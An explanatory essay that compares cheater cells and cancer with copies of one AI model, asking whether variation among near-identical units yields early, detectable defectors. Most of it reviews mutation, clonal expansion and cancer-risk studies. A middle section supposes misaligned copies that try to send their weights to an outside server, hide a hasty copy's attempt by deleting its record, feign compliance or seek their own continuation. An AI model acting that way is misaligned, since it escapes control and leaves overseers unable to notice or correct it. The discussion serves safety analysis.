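# Cheater cells, cancer and copies of an AI: does variation among near-identical units produce early, detectable defectors?

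## Cells of one body and copies of one AI: the comparison and the question

Nearly all the cells of an animal or plant descend from one cell by repeated copying. They carry almost the same genes and mostly work together. Skin cells form a barrier, gut cells absorb food, and most cells stop dividing once the tissue has enough of them. Occasionally a cell acquires a heritable change that makes it multiply or take resources at the body's expense. Biologists call such a cell a cheater, without implying intention. The best-known result of this cheating is cancer. Bodies have evolved many mechanisms, usually called policing, that stop, remove or disadvantage cheater cells.

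Copies of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are also near-identical. A developer trains a model once and may then run thousands of copies at the same time. Some researchers worry that such a model could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend and would reject. They disagree about whether all the copies would then behave alike, or whether a few would act too soon and expose the others. Cells offer a comparison with a long evolutionary record. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, put the number of independent origins of multicellular life at 25 or more, though in most of these lineages the cells can still live alone. It is less clear how far the comparison holds, since cells and AI copies differ in what they inherit and in whether natural selection acts on them.

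### How the cells of one body come to differ

A human body contains roughly 10^14 cells, a hundred trillion, on the estimate in *Animal Cell Differentiation Patterns Suppress Somatic Evolution*. Because they all come from a single fertilised egg, they form a clone: a group descended from one ancestor by copying, and so genetically near-identical. The copying is very accurate but not perfect. Before each division a human cell duplicates about six billion letters of DNA, and a few of them come out wrong. *Reconstruction of cell diversity and cell lineages from somatic mutations* gives an estimate of 2.8 new mutations per cell at each replication in early human development, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.4 to 3.3. *Grave-to-cradle* divides the period and reports 3.8 per division up to the four-cell stage and 1.2 after it. The figures do not match exactly, but both amount to a handful of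 letters at a time. Biologists call these changes somatic mutations when they occur in somatic cells, the body cells that leave no descendants in the next generation. (The other cells, which produce eggs and sperm, make up the germ line.)

A cell passes its mutations to all its descendants, so differences between lineages build up with age. According to *The Dynamics of Somatic Mutagenesis During Life in Humans*, a newborn's blood stem cells carry about 40 mutations each, and an adult's each gain 14 to 17 more every year. At that rate, a blood stem cell in a sixty-year-old would carry around a thousand, or one changed DNA letter in every six million. The cells of an old body are therefore still extremely similar, though hardly any two are identical.

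People can avoid only some of this variation. Ultraviolet light drives more than 80% of the mutational process behind melanoma, a skin cancer, whereas processes internal to the body account for more than 95% of that behind gliomas, a type of brain tumour. Laplane, Lamoureux and colleagues cite these figures in *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression* (2025) and make the general point that any system that replicates will sometimes make mistakes.

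Variation matters because natural selection can act on any population whose members differ in heritable ways that affect how well they survive and reproduce, including the cells in a tissue. Most mutations have no effect on the cell or damage it. Occasionally, a mutation lets a cell divide more often or survive longer than its neighbours, and the cell's descendants then take up a growing share of the tissue. Researchers call this a driver mutation. It benefits the lineage that carries it and may kill the body. Selection among bodies pushes the other way, because animals whose cells limit their division live long enough to have offspring. *Animal Cell Differentiation Patterns Suppress Somatic Evolution* describes this as a "fundamental conflict" between two levels of selection and argues that working bodies could not have emerged until evolution had produced ways to suppress selection among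 cells.

A mutation in a somatic cell normally disappears when the body dies, so selection among cells starts afresh in each new body. Defences against cheating, by contrast, pass through the germ line and improve over many generations. Howe and colleagues conclude that most cancers are short-sighted cheats: a tumour may adapt in simple ways, for example to local conditions inside the tissue, but it doesn't last long enough to evolve anything complex. They hesitate to class cancer cells with the cheats found in insect colonies and among bacteria, which do leave descendants. One reason for care with the AI comparison is that bodies face new and unrefined cheaters with very old defences, while the people who run AI systems have had only a few years to develop theirs.

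*Cancer and intercellular cooperation* questions whether the inside of an organism provides the conditions for selection among cells, and warns that explaining how bodies first evolved does not by itself explain how tumours arise today. Laplane and colleagues do treat the cell as a unit of selection, but they note that a driver mutation produces a tumour only if it occurs in a suitable type of cell and the surrounding tissue permits the growth. Two-level selection therefore explains why cheating is possible in a clone, but researchers have to measure how often it happens.

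### Hamilton's rule, and what it leaves open

The standard explanation for why cells would give up their own reproduction comes from the evolutionary biologist William D. Hamilton. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* states it as a rule that selection favours a gene for helping when rb > c, where c is the reproduction the helper gives up, b is the reproduction the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness.

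Relatedness measures how much more likely two interacting units are to share a gene than two units drawn at random. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* gives one way to compute it:

R = (Q − Q̄) / (1 − Q̄)

Q is the probability that the helper and the recipient carry the same version of the gene, and Q̄ is that probability for two random members of the population. If the helper and the recipient are certain to match but random pairs are not, R equals 1.

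Suppose a cell gives up 2 copies of its genes in the next generation by becoming skin, and its work lets other cells pass on 3 additional copies. In a perfect clone r = 1, so rb = 3, which exceeds the cost of 2, and selection favours the sacrifice. Between full siblings r = 0.5, so rb = 1.5, and selection does not favour it. *The Meaning of Death* points out, for single-clone infections by parasites, that the rule reduces to b > c when r = 1, so any act whose benefit to the group exceeds its cost to the helper can spread. High relatedness therefore permits cooperation as extreme as the permanent sterility of skin or nerve cells.

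It does not prevent new mutants, because the r in Hamilton's rule is relatedness at the gene that controls the behaviour, whereas people usually quote an average over all genes. A new mutation that switches off a cell's restraint exists only in that cell. As Howe and colleagues explain, the mutant's relatedness to its neighbours at that position in the DNA is 0, however closely the other six billion letters match. With the numbers above, rb is now 0 × 3 = 0 while the cost of restraint is still 2, so selection favours a lineage that drops the restraint.

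In chronic lung infections, *Pseudomonas* cells secrete molecules that capture iron, which every nearby cell can use. Mutants that stop secreting these molecules save the resources needed to make them, still take up iron, and spread. High relatedness therefore explains why a clone starts out cooperating, but it doesn't guarantee that every later member will continue to cooperate.

### What cells contribute, and how they cheat

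Cooperation between cells involves several kinds of behaviour, each of which can fail. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) reviewed cancer and cancer-like growths in animals, plants, fungi and algae and identified five foundations on which all complex bodies depend. It defines cheating as a breakdown of shared rules that gives the cheating cell a reproductive advantage, without implying that the cell has an evolved strategy. *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer* (Maley, Boddy and colleagues, 2025) proposed a sixth foundation, proximity maintenance, because none of the original five properly explained why cancer cells leave their tissue.

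| Foundation | Form of cheating that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Inhibition of proliferation | The cell divides when it should not |
| Controlled cell death | The cell survives when it should die |
| Division of labour | The cell fails to specialise and does no useful work |
| Resource allocation and transport | The cell takes more than its share, for instance by causing new blood vessels to grow towards it |
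| Maintenance of the extracellular environment | The cell damages the supporting material around it or fouls it with waste |
| Proximity maintenance (proposed in 2025) | The cell detaches, invades other tissue and spreads |

Aktipis and colleagues sort the five original forms of cheating into two groups. Excess division and failure to die are demographic cheating, which adds cells and eventually produces a lump. Cheating on labour, resources or environment is economic. On its own, economic cheating might leave a tissue short of nutrients or badly organised without producing a tumour, so cheaters that do not multiply could be harder to detect. Every case of cancer or cancer-like growth in their survey involved both groups, though that may partly be because people are more likely to notice and report growths.

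An animal among cheaters can sometimes walk away, but cells in a tissue cannot. Maley and colleagues suggest that this constraint led to the evolution of the immune system and other means of removing cheaters in place. Some policing happens within the cell. The standard example is the gene TP53, which responds to signals about DNA damage and faulty proteins. Its protein can halt division, start repairs or, if the damage is too great, trigger the cell's death. Outside the cell, immune cells destroy abnormal cells, and tissue structure restricts where cells can move. Salzet (2026), in *Cancer, collapse, and the politics of somatic evolution*, adds that only a small number of stem cells, in sheltered positions, keep the ability to divide indefinitely, which leaves fewer lineages in which dangerous mutations can accumulate. He describes all this as a social contract, but notes that cells have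 no intentions and negotiate nothing.

None of these mechanisms is perfect, and they did not have to be perfect to evolve. *Principles of cooperation across systems* observes that bodies suppress cheating strongly and long enough to reach reproductive age. It also argues that all large cooperative systems need redundant layers of checks, including those whose members are genetically identical or nearly so.

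### Weights, instances and the question about AI

A language model such as Claude or ChatGPT is, at bottom, a very large set of learned numbers, which engineers call its weights. Training fixes the weights, and the developer then loads them onto many computers. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, described the arrangement in a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced on his weblog: every server loads the same model file, and the file never changes. Each running use of the model is an instance, or copy, with its own instructions, its own conversation and its own random choices, since the software normally picks each word partly by chance. Instances generally share no memory, and many exist only briefly to complete one small part of a larger job, as *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (2026) notes. Their numbers can be large. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution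 and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite a report by OpenAI that it ran about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. (An agent is an instance that carries out a task over many steps, usually with access to software tools.)

Two instances of the same model have exactly the same weights, whereas two blood cells from an old person differ by hundreds of mutations. Hamilton's rule doesn't apply to a population of identical instances. If every member carries the same version of everything, the average similarity, Q̄, equals 1, so the formula for relatedness divides by zero and selection has no heritable differences to act on. Whether instances cooperate must therefore depend on their training and circumstances.

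If a developer misses a flaw and releases a misaligned model, and customers run many copies of it, would differences among the copies make some of them defect early and visibly? An early defector here is an instance that acts openly on a misaligned aim before the action could succeed, which gives people a chance to notice and respond.

Copies of an AI with identical weights may still behave differently. In the evolutionary model that Lo and Zhao extend to AI, individuals of one type inherit the same probability of a given behaviour, but each makes its own draw, so a population of a single type can contain a mixture of behaviours. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 copies run for a week and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of openly defecting during that week. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one defects is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%. If all the copies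 make the same choice, the chance falls to 1 in 10,000, and they would all defect in the same week.

Real copies must lie between these extremes, and there are reasons to expect them to behave much alike. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which is about using AI agents for safety research, lists shared weights, architectures, training data and training pressure as sources of correlated error. Lo and Zhao add shared infrastructure, through which one fault can reach many instances at once. People already disagree about whether shared weights would produce simultaneous action, for example in the online discussion *homogeneity vs heterogeneity in ai takeoff scenarios*.

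The answer matters because people have time to correct a model that fails early and visibly, but may have none left if the first failure they see is already large. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* gives human oversight the task of finding harmful values before they proliferate.

### Two ways to match cells with copies

There are two reasonable choices for which part of an AI system corresponds to the body, and they lead to opposite conclusions about policing. The biology does not determine which one to use.

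Suppose a company runs its computer systems on a thousand copies of a misaligned model, and one copy tries to send the weights to an outside server months before such an attempt could succeed. In the first matching, the body is the human-run system (the company with its staff and machines), and the misbehaving copy is the cheater cell. Staff police it by reading the logs and shutting the copy down. The better they do this, the less harm follows and the sooner they learn that something is wrong with the model.

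Most published comparisons take this form. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) compares features of the immune system with safeguards for AI. It pairs helper T cells, which coordinate an immune response, with methods that combine evidence from a model's behaviour and its internal workings. *Norms at a Price* (2026) draws on the biologist Michael Levin's view that cancer cells have lost some of their connection to the rest of the body but are no more selfish than other cells. The paper suggests that something similar happens as populations of AI agents grow and the agents observe one another less.

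In Lo and Zhao's model, policing AI systems may favour those that only appear to comply if people judge the systems imperfectly and penalise them heavily.

The second matching treats the same thousand copies as the body. They share an aim that the company would reject, and the copy that acted too soon is now the cheater cell because it puts that aim at risk. The other copies do the policing, and might block the attempt or delete the record of it. If they succeed, the staff get no warning and continue to trust the model.

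Tumour cells are cheaters with respect to the patient's body, but they may cooperate with one another. They can produce growth factors for one another and help hide their neighbours from immune attack. Scientific American's *How Evolution Helps Us Understand Cancer and Control It* reports a study in which clusters of tumour cells in the bloodstream were 23 to 50 times as likely as single cells to start new tumours. Salzet describes how some cells within the tumour benefit from these shared products without contributing any. Whether a cell counts as a cheater therefore depends on which group it is judged against. Similarly, an AI copy that betrays a misaligned group of copies may benefit people.

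The second matching also requires that misaligned copies form a group. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, points out that a copy's goals might be indexical, meaning they refer to the copy itself. If a thousand copies with identical weights each aim to keep themselves running, they have a thousand different aims, and one copy's success need not matter to another. If instead each aims to keep the model in existence, they share a purpose and perhaps have a reason to restrain the hasty ones. The paper leaves open which description fits, and the answer could vary from model to model.

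Some evidence suggests that AI agents can police one another, though it comes from an artificial setting and concerns agents that start out well-behaved. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) simulates a small farming economy in which agents built on language models grow hops and barley and trade them to make beer. The agents all start with the same written principles, which then drift. Populations whose principles required them to enforce altruism in others stayed altruistic longer than populations without enforcement, but their altruism eventually collapsed too. The experiment builds in this drift, and ordinary copies with fixed weights may have nothing like it. Still, the mechanism does not depend on the content of the rule, so enforcement that preserves a good norm for a while could presumably do the same for a bad one.

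Evidence about cells therefore bears on AI copies only if it helps show how often defectors arise, what suppresses them, and when they are detected. How often they arise depends on both the rate per copy and the number of copies, because a very rare event becomes likely in a large enough population. For AI, it also matters who suppresses the defectors, since people are safer when they do it themselves and may be in more danger when the copies do it for them. The detection lag, which is the time between a cheating lineage's origin and its discovery, may be shorter or longer than the time the lineage needs to do serious harm.

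## Mutant cells in healthy skin, gullet and blood

Sequencing a tumour shows a lineage that became cancer, but not how many others acquired driver mutations and never caused harm. To count those, researchers had to look in healthy tissue, where a mutation carried by a few hundred cells is easily missed among the millions in an ordinary sample. Most of the mutant cells they found are at most partial cheaters, because they still do the tissue's normal work while carrying a mutation that helped their lineage take space from its neighbours.

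### Eyelid skin and the lining of the oesophagus

Martincorena, Roshan and colleagues (2015), in *High burden and pervasive positive selection of somatic mutations*, studied normal-looking eyelid skin that surgeons had removed from four people aged 55 to 73 to correct drooping lids. They cut the skin into 234 pieces of 0.8 to 4.7 square millimetres and read 74 cancer genes in each piece about 500 times. Small pieces and repeated reading allowed them to detect a mutation present in only 1% of the cells in a piece. They found 3,760 mutations.

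A mutation may be common by chance, so the team needed a test for selection. Silent mutations, which leave a gene's protein unchanged, rarely affect the cell, so their number indicates how often the gene mutates regardless of selection. If protein-altering mutations occur ω times as often as this background rate predicts, selection must account for a share (ω − 1)/ω of them. A ratio of 2.2, for example, gives 1.2/2.2, or about 55%. The method estimates how many of the mutations are drivers but can't identify which ones.

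By this estimate, 18–32% of the skin cells carried a driver mutation. The most common were in *NOTCH1*, a gene that helps to control when a dividing cell specialises. Five square centimetres of eyelid contained more *NOTCH1* mutations than a catalogue of over 5,000 cancers. The skin came from only four donors, but *A clinically annotated post-mortem approach to study multi-organ somatic mutational clonality*, a later study of skin from body donors, found similar shares, with a *NOTCH1* mutation in about 15% of cells and a *TP53* mutation in 5%.

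Eyelids get a lot of sunlight, so they might be a special case. Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues (2018), in *Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age*, studied the oesophagus, or gullet, in the same way. They took 844 samples from nine deceased organ donors aged 20 to 75, none with a known disease of the oesophagus, and sequenced the same number of cancer genes. All of the tissue looked healthy under the microscope. The cells had only about a tenth as many mutations as sun-exposed skin of similar age, but driver mutations were more common. In the middle-aged and elderly donors, 2–37% of the cells carried a *TP53* mutation and 12–80% a *NOTCH1* mutation, compared with 1–6% for *NOTCH1* in the three donors under 40.

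*TP53* mutations occur in over 90% of squamous cell carcinomas of the oesophagus, the type of cancer that grows from this lining, but *NOTCH1* mutations occur in only about 10%. If 10% of normal cells carry a *TP53* mutation and 90% of cancers start from such cells, a cell with the mutation is (0.9/0.1) ÷ (0.1/0.9) = 81 times as likely to start a cancer as a cell without it. If 40% of normal cells carry a *NOTCH1* mutation and 10% of cancers start from them, the same calculation gives about 0.17, so a cell with that mutation is about one-sixth as likely to start a cancer. These figures are only illustrative, and they assume that the mutation came first. Some tumours may acquire their *TP53* mutation later, which would make 81 too high.

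### Cheek swabs from a thousand people

Thirteen donors are too few to show what is typical of a population. *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale* (Lawson, Abascal and colleagues, 2025) analysed cheek swabs posted in by 1,042 volunteers from a British twin register, with a median age of 68, and 371 blood samples from the same group. The method reads both strands of each DNA molecule and accepts a mutation only if they agree. This keeps errors below five per billion letters, which is low enough to detect a mutation present in a single cell.

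The cheek cells contained an estimated 62,000 driver mutations in 46 genes. In older people, 10–20% of the cells carried at least one. About 90% of the mutations were present in fewer than one in a thousand copies of the gene, so nearly all the clones were tiny. Among donors aged 65 to 85, about 3% of cells had a *TP53* mutation, compared with 69% of head and neck cancers. For *NOTCH1* the figures were 10% and 16%, which suggests that *NOTCH1* mutations in the mouth make little difference to a cell's chance of becoming cancerous.

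The share of mutant cells rose roughly linearly with age, mainly because older people had more small clones. The largest clone in each person grew slowly or stopped growing. Lawson and colleagues infer that something limits clone size, and they think this limit must be a major barrier to cancer. Dave (2026), in *Uncovering the hidden mutational landscape of the oral epithelium*, classes the study as cross-sectional, so the evidence for the limit comes from comparing people of different ages rather than following individual clones over time.

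Measurements from human eyelids give some independent support. Clones with *TP53* mutations averaged 0.33 square millimetres, while clones with only neutral mutations averaged 0.15. In mice exposed to ultraviolet light, *TP53* clones grow almost exponentially at first. If the human clones had kept growing like that for decades, the difference in size would be far greater, so Martincorena and colleagues concluded that their growth must slow early on.

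### Clones that displace tumours

*The Molecular Characterization of Genetic Abnormalities in Esophageal Squamous Cell Carcinoma*, a review, describes experiments in which researchers gave mice diethylnitrosamine, a chemical in tobacco smoke that causes mutations. Mutant clones then spread through the lining of the oesophagus by displacing less competitive cells. The experiments suggest that this growth stops because a mutation's advantage depends on the neighbouring cells. When two clones of similar fitness met, neither could easily displace the other, and their cells went back towards the normal balance of division and loss.

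Some of the treated mice also developed small early tumours scattered through the lining. Colom, Herms and colleagues (2021) found in *Mutant clones in normal epithelium outcompete and eliminate emerging tumors* that most of these tumours disappeared because mutant clones in the surrounding tissue displaced them. Whether a tumour survived depended on the mutations in neighbouring cells as well as its own. The clones therefore acted as a kind of policing, though presumably only as a by-product of their own spread.

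*Cell competition* describes mice in which researchers blocked Notch signalling, the pathway that includes *NOTCH1*, in some cells of the oesophagus. The descendants of those cells eventually replaced every normal cell in the lining. A year or more later, the mice were healthy and had no tumours there. The dividing layer was about 30% more crowded, and its cells were again producing dividing and specialised cells in balanced numbers. *Simulations reveal that different responses to cell crowding determine the expansion* reports that, in computer simulations, clones with blocked Notch signalling also crowded out *TP53* mutants. Abby, Dentro and colleagues (2023), in *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium*, report that *Notch1* mutations help clones to spread but impair the growth of tumours.

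It is less certain that this happens in people. The low share of *NOTCH1* mutations in human oesophageal cancers fits the mouse results, but the cheek data suggest a neutral effect, and nobody can repeat the experiments on humans. Other clones also spread without leading to cancer. In ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, clones with mutations that dampen inflammatory signals expand through the lining of the colon, but colon cancers rarely carry these mutations, according to the review *Immunomodulation by Inflammation during Liver and Gastrointestinal Tumorigenesis and Aging*. In the eyelids, some of the largest clones had mutations in *FGFR3*, a gene associated with a common skin growth that never becomes malignant. The size of a clone in solid tissue can therefore be a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

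### Clonal haematopoiesis

Clone size is more informative in blood. The descendants of one mutant stem cell sometimes come to make up a substantial part of a person's blood, which doctors call clonal haematopoiesis (haematopoiesis is the production of blood cells). Lawson and colleagues found that both the total share of mutant blood cells and the size of the largest clone grow almost exponentially with age.

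In *Age-Related Clonal Hematopoiesis Associated with Adverse Outcomes*, Jaiswal, Fontanillas and colleagues (2014) measured how common clonal hematopoiesis is by looking for known cancer mutations in 160 genes in blood DNA from 17,182 people. Most of these people had taken part in studies of diabetes.

| Age | People tested | Share with a detectable mutant clone |
|---|---|---|
| 20–39 | 1,095 | 0.1% |
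| 40–49 | 2,894 | 1.7% |
| 50–59 | 5,441 | 2.5% |
| 60–69 | 5,002 | 5.6% |
| 70–79 | 2,300 | 9.5% |
| 80–89 | 317 | 11.7% |
| 90 and over | 103 | 18.4% |

Genovese, Kähler and colleagues (2014), in *Clonal Hematopoiesis and Blood-Cancer Risk Inferred from Blood DNA Sequence*, examined 12,380 Swedes and found similar rates, 0.9% of people under 50 and 10.4% of those over 65. Their definition was somewhat broader because they also counted people who had at least three somatic mutations but no known driver.

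These percentages depend on how sensitive the test is. Jaiswal and colleagues could usually detect a single-letter mutation only if it appeared in at least 3.5% of the copies of a gene. A cell has two copies and normally only one is mutated, so a clone had to make up about 7% of the blood cells to be detected. Lawson and colleagues used a more sensitive method and found an average of 11.9 protein-altering mutations per person in 14 driver genes. Most older people probably have small mutant clones, but the table includes only people with large ones.

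Few of these people develop blood cancer. Jaiswal and colleagues had follow-up data on 3,342 people, for a median of almost eight years. Blood cancer appeared in 5 of the 134 with a detectable clone and in 11 of the other 3,208. After adjustment for age, sex and diabetes, people with a clone had about 11 times the risk (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 32.6). Their risk was only about 0.5% a year, rising to about 1% for those whose mutation appeared in more than a tenth of the copies of the gene, which means roughly a fifth of their blood cells.

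The clones may be harmful even though their cancer risk is low. Jaiswal and colleagues found that carriers had an overall death rate 1.4 times as high as non-carriers and twice the risk of coronary heart disease. Genovese and colleagues found the same increase in deaths, but attributed it to cancer and to carriers being more likely to smoke.

### How many carriers for one cancer?

Suppose a doctor tests 1,000 people in their seventies for clonal haematopoiesis. About 95 will have a detectable clone. If each of them has a 0.5% chance of developing blood cancer in the next year, the doctor should expect about 0.5 cancers among them (95 × 0.005). To expect one case within a year, the doctor would have to follow 200 carriers (1/0.005), which would mean testing about 2,100 people.

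Even with 200 carriers, the chance that at least one develops cancer during the year is only about 63% (1 − 0.995^200). The doctor would need around 600 to raise it to 95%. Over ten years, each carrier's risk adds up to about 5%, so she would need only 20 carriers to expect one case. If she follows only people with the larger clones, whose risk is 1% a year, she needs 100 to expect one case in a year.

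All these results depend on the five cancers that Jaiswal and colleagues observed among carriers. With so few cases, the yearly risk could be from about 0.15% to 1.1%, so the true answer could lie between roughly 90 and 650 carriers. The calculation also applies one average risk to everyone in their seventies.

The test would also miss many cancers. About 1,900 of the 2,100 people tested would have no detectable clone. If their risk is one-eleventh that of the carriers, or about 0.045% a year, they would have 0.9 cases in the same year, almost as many as the carriers. Genovese and colleagues found a similar split in real data. Of the 31 blood cancers they recorded more than six months after sampling, 13 arose in people who already had a detectable clone and 18 in people without one.

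### Finding a variant before it changes anything visible

Sequencing can reveal a mutant lineage long before the blood functions differently. Jaiswal and colleagues found that carriers had normal white cell counts, platelet counts and haemoglobin levels. The only significant difference from non-carriers was a slightly wider spread in red cell size, which a doctor would be unlikely to notice. The team retested 13 people after four to eight years and found every original mutation still present, though more than half had stayed at the same level or declined slightly. None of the 13 had blood cancer.

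Occasionally the early finding would have mattered. One of the Swedish participants gave blood 34 months before doctors diagnosed acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. In that first sample, 24% of the copies of the *TP53* gene already carried a mutation, and some cells were missing parts of chromosomes 5 and 17. By the time of diagnosis, 86% of the copies carried the mutation and more chromosomes had changed. Genovese and colleagues traced the leukaemia to one branch of the original clone.

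A mutant clone alone is a weak sign of danger, because many people have one and few become ill from it. The gene involved and, in blood, the size of the clone are considerably better indicators. Screening for mutant clones also depends on each cheating lineage inheriting its own mutation, so it could not pick out a likely defector among AI instances with the same weights.

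## Human tumours: how many changes a cell needs and how long it stays unseen

Mutant clones cover much of an older person's skin and gullet, but very few of them turn into cancers. The usual explanation is that a cell needs several changes before it can form a malignant tumour (one that invades other tissue), and most lineages never acquire all of them. If so, a body contains many cells with some of these changes long before it develops a cancer.

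### Estimating the number of changes from death rates

In the early 1950s, several researchers noticed that the death rate from cancer among adults rises roughly with the sixth power of age. One of them, C. O. Nordling, suggested in 1953 that a cancer cell results from seven successive mutations. Armitage and Doll tested the idea in *The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis* (1954), using deaths from 17 types of cancer in England and Wales in 1950 and 1951.

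Suppose that a cell must undergo k changes in a fixed order, and that each change is rare and equally likely at any age. If the first occurs at a rate of p₁ per year, the chance that a given cell has undergone it by age t is about p₁t. The chance of the first k − 1 changes is about p₁t × p₂t × … × pₖ₋₁t, divided by (k − 1)! because only one of the possible orders counts. The last change then arrives at rate pₖ. For a tissue of N cells, the rate of new cancers at age t is therefore approximately as follows, in the form that *Cancer models, genomic instability and somatic cellular Darwinian evolution* gives:

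I(t) = N p₁p₂…pₖ t^(k−1) / (k − 1)!

Only t varies here, so the rate rises as age to the power k − 1. If seven changes are needed, the rate rises by a factor of 2⁶, or 64, between ages 35 and 70, whereas it only doubles if two are needed. A graph of the logarithm of the death rate against the logarithm of age should be a straight line with a slope of k − 1.

Armitage and Doll found slopes between 4.97 and 6.48 for cancers of the oesophagus, stomach, colon, rectum and pancreas, and took these slopes to mean six or seven changes. Cancers of the lung, bladder, prostate, breast, ovary and womb did not follow a straight line. Armitage and Doll attributed this to causes whose strength varies. For example, hormone levels change over a lifetime, and the oldest people in the 1950 figures belonged to generations that had smoked fewer cigarettes. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory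 hard to refute, because some history of exposure could account for almost any curve.

They did not claim to have proved that cancer takes seven steps, or assume that the changes were mutations. Fewer steps would give the same curve if one of them became more frequent with age. Deaths from coronary thrombosis and gastric ulcers also rise steeply with age, and they doubted that all these diseases shared one mechanism. Three years later, Armitage and Doll (1957), in *A Two-stage Theory of Carcinogenesis in Relation to the Age Distribution*, offered an explanation with only two stages. Death rates also reflect the time a tumour spends growing. Ashley (1969), in *The two "hit" and multiple "hit" theories of carcinogenesis*, mentions an analysis of stomach cancer in men that fitted the figures with five mutations and about 17 years of growth before symptoms.

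### Retinoblastoma and the two-hit result

Retinoblastoma, a childhood cancer of the retina, allowed a more direct test because some children inherit the first change. *The genetics of retinoblastoma* (Cowell, 1991) reports that it affects about one young child in 20,000 and that about 40% of cases have a genetic basis. *Mutation and Cancer* (Knudson, 1971) used 48 cases and earlier reports to propose that the disease takes two mutations. In the inherited form, every retinal cell has the first mutation from the start and needs only one more. In the non-inherited form, both mutations must occur in the same lineage of retinal cells.

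If each cell of a carrier needs only one more rare event to start a tumour, the number of tumours per child should follow the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. Knudson found a good fit with an average of three tumours per child. That average implies that about 5% of carriers (e⁻³) should have no tumour. If tumours are equally likely in either eye, about 35% of carriers should have them in one eye and 60% in both. Cowell puts the share of carriers without tumours at about 10%, somewhat higher than the calculated 5%.

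The ages at diagnosis provided a second test. If a single event is enough to cause a tumour, and that event is equally likely at any time, the logarithm of the share of children not yet diagnosed falls in a straight line with age. Knudson (1989), in *Hereditary cancers*, recalls that diagnoses followed such a line in children with tumours in both eyes, nearly all of whom had the inherited form. In children with a tumour in one eye, most of whom did not have the inherited form, diagnoses followed a curve compatible with two events.

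The developing retina goes through roughly ten million cell divisions, so three tumours per carrier implies one second mutation in about three million divisions. For the non-inherited form, similar rates predict between 1 and 10 cases per 100,000 children, and the actual figure is about 3. A carrier, who needs one mutation fewer, can therefore expect about 100,000 times as many tumours as a child who starts without the mutation (3 compared with 0.00003), which makes the disease nearly certain in carriers and very rare in other children.

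Geneticists later found that the two mutations usually disable the two copies of a single gene, *RB1*. *Phosphorylation of pRb* describes an exception, a small group of retinoblastomas that have no detectable *RB1* mutation but carry extra copies of another gene, *MYCN*.

### Driver mutations and slow steps

Sequencing has since let researchers count driver mutations in tumours. In *Universal Patterns of Selection in Cancer and Somatic Tissues*, Martincorena, Raine and colleagues (2017) examined 7,664 tumours of 29 types, using silent mutations to estimate the background rate, much as in the study of eyelid skin. They estimated that tumours carry about four driver mutations on average. The average was below one in thyroid and testicular cancers and above ten in endometrial and colorectal cancers. About half of the drivers lay outside the 369 cancer genes already known.

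These figures include only single-letter changes that alter a protein. They miss larger events, such as the gain or loss of part of a chromosome, so an average below one does not mean that a thyroid cancer needs no changes. The team also compared tumours at the earliest clinical stage with tumours that had spread widely, and found no significant difference in the number of drivers.

The estimates of four drivers and seven steps do not necessarily conflict, because the two methods count different things. Death rates can show only the rate-limiting steps, which are slow enough to determine when a cancer appears. Martincorena and colleagues point out that these steps can include events other than driver mutations and can exclude some drivers.

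The simple model has a more serious weakness, which is that it leaves out the growth of partly changed clones. In his 1989 lecture, Knudson objected that seven steps would require very high mutation rates, and that the model ignores the constant birth and death of cells in the tissues where most cancers start. He and Suresh Moolgavkar had shown that two rate-limiting steps can fit the same data if cells with one change multiply:

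I(t) = μ₁μ₂ ∫₀ᵗ X(s) e^((α−β)(t−s)) ds

X(s) is the number of normal cells at age s, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the rates of the two mutations. Cells with one mutation divide at rate α and specialise at rate β, after which they no longer divide. A cell that acquires its first mutation at age s therefore has, on average, e^((α−β)(t−s)) dividing descendants by age t, and any of them can acquire the second mutation.

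Suppose that the number of normal cells is constant and partly changed clones grow by a net 12% a year. The formula then gives a cancer rate about 68 times as high at 70 as at 35, close to the 64-fold rise that seven steps give without growth. The two curves differ at other ages, but real death rates are too uncertain to tell them apart easily.

Yasui and Liu (2025), in *Single rate-limiting event of carcinogenesis*, used American records of 140,566 people with cancer in one kidney, of whom 2,316 later developed a separate cancer in the other. The risk in the second kidney stayed constant for decades, whatever the patient's age at the first diagnosis, though it should have increased every year if that kidney still had to accumulate several changes. Earlier studies had found the same constant risk in the second breast. In the Armitage–Doll formula, a constant rate means that k = 1, so these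 organs seem to contain a stable number of cells that need only one more step.

Yasui and Liu argue that this last step is the critical one. They suggest that it may not be a mutation, because the risk of lung cancer stays roughly constant after a smoker quits. They hypothesize that the number of waiting cells is stable because a few large clones eventually fill the tissue and stop expanding. Their model fits pancreatic cancer about as well with 10 or 13 steps as with seven, and it doesn't fit Hodgkin lymphoma or testicular cancer at all. The rise of cancer with age is therefore good evidence that most cancers need more than one change, but poor evidence of how many.

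### How many cells are part of the way there?

Suppose a tissue has 10⁸ dividing cells, a cancer needs four changes, and each cell has a 1 in 1,000 chance of undergoing each change during a lifetime. These numbers are illustrative, as are the clone sizes in the table. If the changes are independent and give no growth advantage, the expected number of cells carrying a given set of changes falls by a factor of 1,000 with each change added to the set.

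| Assumption | Cells with 1 change | With 2 | With 3 | With 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clone grows | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Each cell with one change grows into a clone of 100 | 10 million | 10,000 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Each cell with a second change also grows into a clone of 100 | 10 million | 1 million | 1,000 | 1 |

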